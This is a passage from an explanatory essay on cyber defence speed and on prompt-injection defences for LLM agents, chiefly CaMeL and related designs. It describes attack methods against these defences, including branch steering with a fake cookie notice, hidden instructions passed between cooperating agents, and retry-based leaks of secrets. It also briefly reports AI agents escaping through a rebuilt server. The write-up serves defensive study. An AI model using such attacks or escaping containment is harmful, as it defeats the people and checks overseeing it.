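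The same 78-minute wait would also delay every good update, and it is longer than an entire one-hour intrusion. Staged release therefore protects customers in general but leaves anyone currently under attack exposed for longer. A security company could reduce this conflict by offering the new rule to the current victim first. A hospital with an intruder in its patient records might reasonably accept a 1% risk that the rule will crash some computers, though the same risk would be foolish for a hospital with no intruder. But the hospital under attack would have to know about the intruder, and a crash might harm it more than a few more minutes of theft.

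### Whether AI speeds up both sides equally

AI speeds up the defender's release cycle as well as the attacker's revisions, as the hopeful case assumes, but the defender could still fall further behind. AI can speed up nearly everything an attacker does between one attempt and the next. For the defender, it speeds up analysis and writing the most and testing to some extent, but it hardly shortens the wait to see how an update behaves on real computers.

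In the example above, suppose that AI makes both sides think ten times faster. If the intruder spent the whole hour reading output and choosing commands, the intrusion now takes six minutes. The defender decides on a lockout in 1.5 minutes instead of 15, but still needs ten minutes to detect the intruder and five to cut off access, for a total of 16.5 minutes. The lockout used to come half an hour before the intruder finished, and now it comes too late.

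The example understates the defender's chances in some ways. Real intruders also wait for programs to run and files to copy, and the AI intruders of 2026 often took longer than skilled people. Detection can also become faster. Software that detected the intruder in ten seconds and revoked its access in another ten would stop even the six-minute intrusion before it finished. General updates can't be sped up as much. Cutting the six hours of analysis and writing to 36 minutes would still leave almost 33 hours, nearly all of it testing and staged release.

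Failed attempts also do more harm to defenders than to attackers. An attacker can write ten versions of a tool, discard the nine that fail and keep the one that works. If a defender deploys ten versions of a rule and nine of them block legitimate work, each of those nine causes a disruption.

Failed attempts do an attacker little harm unless they lead to lockout, which limits the attacker's advantage. An intruder with one stolen password may be locked out after just two. Some of the defender's mistakes also do little harm. A rule in trial mode only records matches, so it doesn't interrupt anybody, and asking a suspicious user to log in again takes an honest employee perhaps a minute. AI makes it easier to try many such rules at once and keep the good ones, as attackers do with their tools.

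How far a company can automate lockout depends on how disruptive its false alarms are. Suppose a company has 2,000 employees and its software wrongly flags one in a thousand of them each day. If the response is to cut off access until someone from the security team calls back, two people a day may lose an hour's work each, or about 500 hours over a year of 250 working days. If the response is a new login that takes a minute, the yearly total is about eight hours. The company could let software demand a new login at any time but might want a person to approve cutting off access, at least for an employee who runs a hospital's intensive care system or a power station's controls.

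Schwartau recommends that management make that decision before an intrusion, by agreeing which reaction staff should take under which conditions. He has seen companies come almost to a standstill during an attack because they had no such plan. In the example, approving the lockout in advance would remove most of the fifteen minutes spent deciding on it.

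## Defences that do not have to recognise the attack

When an intrusion takes minutes, the victim mostly has to rely on defences that were already in place. Some of these don't weaken as the attacker keeps trying, although Schwartau assumed that they hold for no time. If an employee's account has no permission to open the payroll files, every request from that account to open them fails, however many the attacker makes. The view that speed is the wrong measure depends largely on how much a company can protect in this way.

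### Judging an input or limiting what it can cause

Phishing filters and prompt-injection classifiers detect text that looks malicious, and an attacker can keep changing how the text looks. Defenders can instead limit in advance what the text can cause. Suppose an AI assistant is summarising an email from a stranger. If the assistant can't send messages or open other files while doing so, the worst the email can do is make the summary misleading.

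Web developers made a similar change to protect databases. Many websites used to build database commands by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, so a visitor who typed part of a command instead of a name could make the database reveal or delete records. Developers solved this by fixing the structure of the command first and then inserting the visitor's text, which the database treats only as data. Better detection of malicious input did not solve the problem, as Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. Language models have no equivalent because they read instructions and data as one stream of text, so software outside the model has to keep the two separate.

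Ma and colleagues' adaptive attacks suggest how much it can help to restrict an agent's actions. Vague requests let the attacks past the classifier PIGuard more than half the time on one model. They let the attacks past three defences that restrict the agent's actions in at most 11% of cases. One of the three, DRIFT, also uses a language model to judge whether a text conflicts with the user's task. Revising the attack still raised the overall success rate against DRIFT on the same model from 2.6% to 6.4%.

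### How CaMeL works

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (Debenedetti, Shumailov et al., 2025) divides an agent's work between two language models and ordinary software. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to tell Bob about a 3 pm meeting when his email address is in a chat channel.

1. A planning model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools, but no outside text. It writes a short program that reads the channel, extracts Bob's address and sends the message there.
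2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes all the tool calls.
3. At the extraction step, a second model reads the channel. It has no tools and can only return a value of the kind the program asked for, in this case an email address.
4. The interpreter labels the address with where it came from and who may read it. Anything the program computes from the address should inherit those labels.
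5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against rules that somebody wrote in advance. One rule might be that messages can go only to addresses from a trusted source.

If an attacker posts a message in the channel telling the agent to email the customer list to a stranger, nothing happens, because the program has no such step and the planning model never sees the message. A post claiming that Bob has a new address is more dangerous, because the program will send a message to whatever address the second model finds, and only the rule in step 5 can stop it.

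*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls the guarantee that the planning step provides control-flow integrity. The agent can take only actions allowed by a plan that depends on the user's instruction and other trusted information. Outside text may determine which branch of the plan the agent follows, but it can't add a new one. In the earlier model of lockout, this makes p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, zero for any action outside the plan, so repeated attempts don't help the attacker even if the defender never notices them.

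*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) examined how much of the protection comes from the plan alone. In 97 of 144 combinations of a banking task and an attack, the attacker needed an action that would never appear in the plan, such as a payment when the user had asked only for a summary of recent transactions. In the other 47, the plan could contain an action that the attacker might misuse.

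They then ran CaMeL on these combinations with two language models. Attacks succeeded in none of the 588 completed runs with the data rules on, and in 5 of 622 with the rules off. Most of the protection therefore came from the plan, but these attacks were fixed, and an adaptive attacker would concentrate on the actions already in the plan.

### What the guarantee costs

In CaMeL's original evaluation, which Narisetty and colleagues summarise, the protected agent completed 77% of the tasks in the AgentDojo test suite, compared with 84% for an unprotected one. It also processed nearly three times as much text. The losses were larger in later tests.

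Some of the loss comes from having to plan before seeing any data. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave teams of agents industrial maintenance tasks, with CaMeL's data rules switched off. CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Weak planners do much worse. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) tested 15 openly available models, most of them small, and CaMeL reduced the average from 59.4% to 24.9%. With one model, 68% of the runs never produced a working program.

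The data rules also make the models complete fewer tasks. In the banking tests by Garby and colleagues, the two models completed 67% and 71% of tasks with the rules off, but 37.5% with them on.

Standard tests may also make planning in advance look easier than it is. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan after seeing something new. It introduces 60 tasks that all require this, and in which outside text contains some instructions the agent needs to follow, such as a checkout page's instruction to log in first. CaMeL and other defences that depend on an initial plan lost much of their usefulness on these tasks.

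Planning is harder for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, because the plan has to anticipate pop-ups, failed clicks and unfamiliar pages. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL for such agents. The agents' plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with about four in AgentDojo, and the agents kept at most 57% of the performance of the best unprotected ones.

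In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), a set of newly generated attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time with no defence, 7.5% with a filter called PromptArmor and 2.5% with CaMeL. But the agent completed 90% of its tasks with the filter and only 27.5% with CaMeL. The filter might be a sensible choice for an agent that books meeting rooms. The 7.5% figure is less reassuring for an agent that can empty a bank account, since an attacker who tailored the wording to the filter would probably succeed more often.

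### Wrong rules and deliberate exceptions

A barrier's protection depends on its rules, and some designs have the agent's own language model write them. Xu and colleagues tested three such designs, and attacks got past Progent on 14 of the 15 models, IPIGuard on 13 and DRIFT on 11. Progent's rules were too permissive in some cases and too strict in others, allowing 676 attacks and reducing the share of ordinary tasks completed from 59.4% to 43.8%. Within the two model families compared, attacks on Progent and IPIGuard succeeded more often as the models got larger. CaMeL's rules, which its designers wrote, let through only 20 attacks in 13,935 runs.

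Xu and colleagues' own design, CapLite, takes the rules away from the model. Fixed software uses each tool's description to identify the details that decide whom or what an action affects, such as the recipient or the amount. The action can go ahead only if the user's request stated those details or the user confirms them. No attack succeeded in 13,935 runs, and two kinds of attack aimed at CapLite's design also failed every time. But under attack, the protected agent completed only 29.0% of its tasks, compared with 50.2% for an unprotected agent. CapLite also does not restrict the wording of messages, so an attacker might still influence what the agent tells a legitimate recipient.

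Strict rules block many useful requests. If a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a file, for example, the amount and account number have to come from the file. Garby and colleagues therefore let their agent's planning model mark exceptions before it sees any outside data. With one model, the agent completed 75% of tasks when exceptions were allowed and 62.5% when they weren't. Attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs across three models. In both, the user had told the agent to pay as a text file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Without the exception, the rules would have blocked the theft, but also a genuine payment.

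The agent could ask the user to approve each exception. Narisetty and colleagues warn that people who receive many such requests get tired of reading them, and that an attacker can try to deceive the person instead of the software. Users can also undermine the labels by accident, because the system trusts text that they copy from a malicious web page into their own request.

An attacker may not need an exception if the plan already contains a choice they can exploit. Foerster and colleagues call this *branch steering*. A plan for browsing the web usually includes a step for closing cookie notices, so the researchers put a fake notice inside an advertisement. The agent clicked on it and went to the attacker's site without departing from its plan. An attacker who can guess what typical plans contain could test many such tricks on a copy of the agent before trying one on a victim.

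### Flaws in the software that enforces the rules

Like any program, the interpreter can have bugs. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter sometimes fails to record where information came from. Suppose a program sets a variable called "rich" to true, then changes it to false if the customer's secret bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the program never changes the variable, so the interpreter never labels it as depending on the balance. The program can then send an email if "rich" is true, which reveals that the balance is high.

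They found another leak in how CaMeL handles failures. When a program fails, the planning model tries again. Whether a rule blocked the program can depend on a secret, so each attempt can leak the answer to one yes-or-no question. By using retries to keep asking, an attacker can find a balance of up to about a million dollars, to the dollar, with twenty questions that each halve the remaining range. An outsider would first have to get the planning model to write such programs, which CaMeL's separation is meant to prevent, so these flaws matter most if that separation has already failed.

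This kind of defence can fail when several protected agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a coordinating agent got information about job applicants from a database agent, then told a third agent to send a summary to a colleague. They hid an instruction in the database to email the information to an outside address. The first two agents followed their plans correctly, but the summary contained the hidden instruction, and the coordinator included it in its request to the third agent. The third agent's planning model treated the instruction as part of a trusted request and added the email to its plan.

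Their remedy is to pass data between agents separately from instructions. In a larger test, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when CaMeL protected each agent individually, and never with the remedy. A similar problem can arise when an agent saves data during one task and reads it during another. *SPA* (2026) describes a design that keeps the labels attached to stored data. The researchers still recommend giving an agent's tools the narrowest permissions possible.

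All these gaps stay the same while an attacker keeps searching for them, and few studies have tested such defences against an attacker who does. Narisetty and colleagues tried an adaptive attack on Progent that disguised the malicious action as a step the user had already authorised. It succeeded 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for a standard attack and 25.8% with no defence. They caution that this was a single hand-written attack on a small model, and that the disguise may have made the instruction less persuasive to the agent.

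### The same approach in a company's network

Companies can limit intruders in similar ways without AI. Suppose an intruder has taken over an accounts clerk's computer at a company that makes bottling machines.

| What the intruder tries | Without restrictions | With restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Opening shared folders | The clerk's account can open all 40 | The account can open only the 3 that the clerk needs |
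| Using an administrator's password from an old file | The password works until someone changes it | The password expired an hour after the company issued it |
| Connecting to the factory's machines | Any office computer can connect | The office network has no connection to the factory |
| Encrypting files and deleting the backups | The company loses both | The clerk's computer can't reach the backups, so the company restores yesterday's files |

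Narrow permissions and separation remove routes an intruder could use, so the intruder gains nothing by trying them faster. Backups make some of the damage reversible, but they don't stop the intrusion or help if the intruder only wants to steal files.

How well short-lived credentials work depends on how fast the intruder is. Suppose an intruder finds one newly issued password every two hours and needs three that work at the same time. If each lasts an hour, the intruder never has more than one that works. An AI intruder that works ten times faster finds one every 12 minutes and has three after 36 minutes. The company can stop this intruder too, without detecting it, by making passwords expire after 20 minutes. The intruder that Sysdig recorded on 10 May 2026 left its stolen cloud keys unused for at least 48 minutes. Keys that lasted half an hour would have expired by then, though the intruder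 might have been able to go back for new ones.

The objections to CaMeL apply here as well. Employees who change jobs often keep their old permissions. An engineer may connect the office to the factory for a repair and forget to remove the connection. Somebody needs access to manage the backups, which makes that person's account a valuable target. If one in a thousand of a company's 50,000 permissions is wrong, there are 50 mistakes to find. A human attacker might give up before finding a useful one, while an AI agent can check everything within its reach.

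Barriers can also make the intruder easier to detect. The clerk has little reason to try 37 forbidden folders, so a series of refusals is a much clearer warning than an unusual-looking file. If the company locks the account after five refusals, the intruder probably has to stop before finding the mistake.

AI agents make it harder to keep permissions narrow. An assistant that manages someone's email, calendar and bills needs access to all three, and an attacker who misleads it may be able to use them in combination. Splitting the work among agents with narrower access limits what an attacker can do by misleading one of them, but only if the agents don't pass the attacker's text to each other as trusted instructions.

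### How quickly defenders repair the barriers

An intruder who finds a flaw in a barrier can get through even if nobody makes a mistake. Repairing one flaw may not be enough. For example, in July 2026 OpenAI's agents got out again through the rebuilt server.

A repair also has to reach the people who need it, and in both of the May 2026 intrusions that Sysdig recorded, it had not. Repairs to research software can be slow too. Garby and colleagues had described the labelling flaw in CaMeL's interpreter by July 2026, but the extended version that Peters-Gill and colleagues published in October still contained it. This delay is weak evidence about commercial products, whose makers have more reason to hurry.

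An interpreter is easier to check in advance than a classifier, because it has a limited amount of code, while attackers can reword a malicious email in endless ways. Its developers can look for flaws before anyone attacks it, and may even be able to rule out a whole class of them. Garby and colleagues wrote a new interpreter and used a proof checker, software that verifies each step of a mathematical proof, to show that leaks like the ones they found in CaMeL can't occur in it. But the proof can't ensure that people label the data sources correctly or make only sensible exceptions.

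Defenders can also check individual plans in advance. Nikolaou and colleagues added a step to CaMeL that examines every path through a plan before the agent starts. It can reject a plan that would disconnect a computer from the company's network without the required approval, then send it back to the planning model for correction. The check sometimes rejects safe plans, but this leaves nothing to undo because the agent hasn't acted yet.

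When the barrier actually blocks an action, the defender does not have to detect the attempt or respond to it in time. Defenders still have to find and fix wrong rules and flawed software before an attacker exploits them, but they can start the day they install a system, which may give them months instead of minutes. AI can help both sides search for flaws during that time. If the attacker finds one first, the victim again has to notice the intrusion and lock the attacker out in time.
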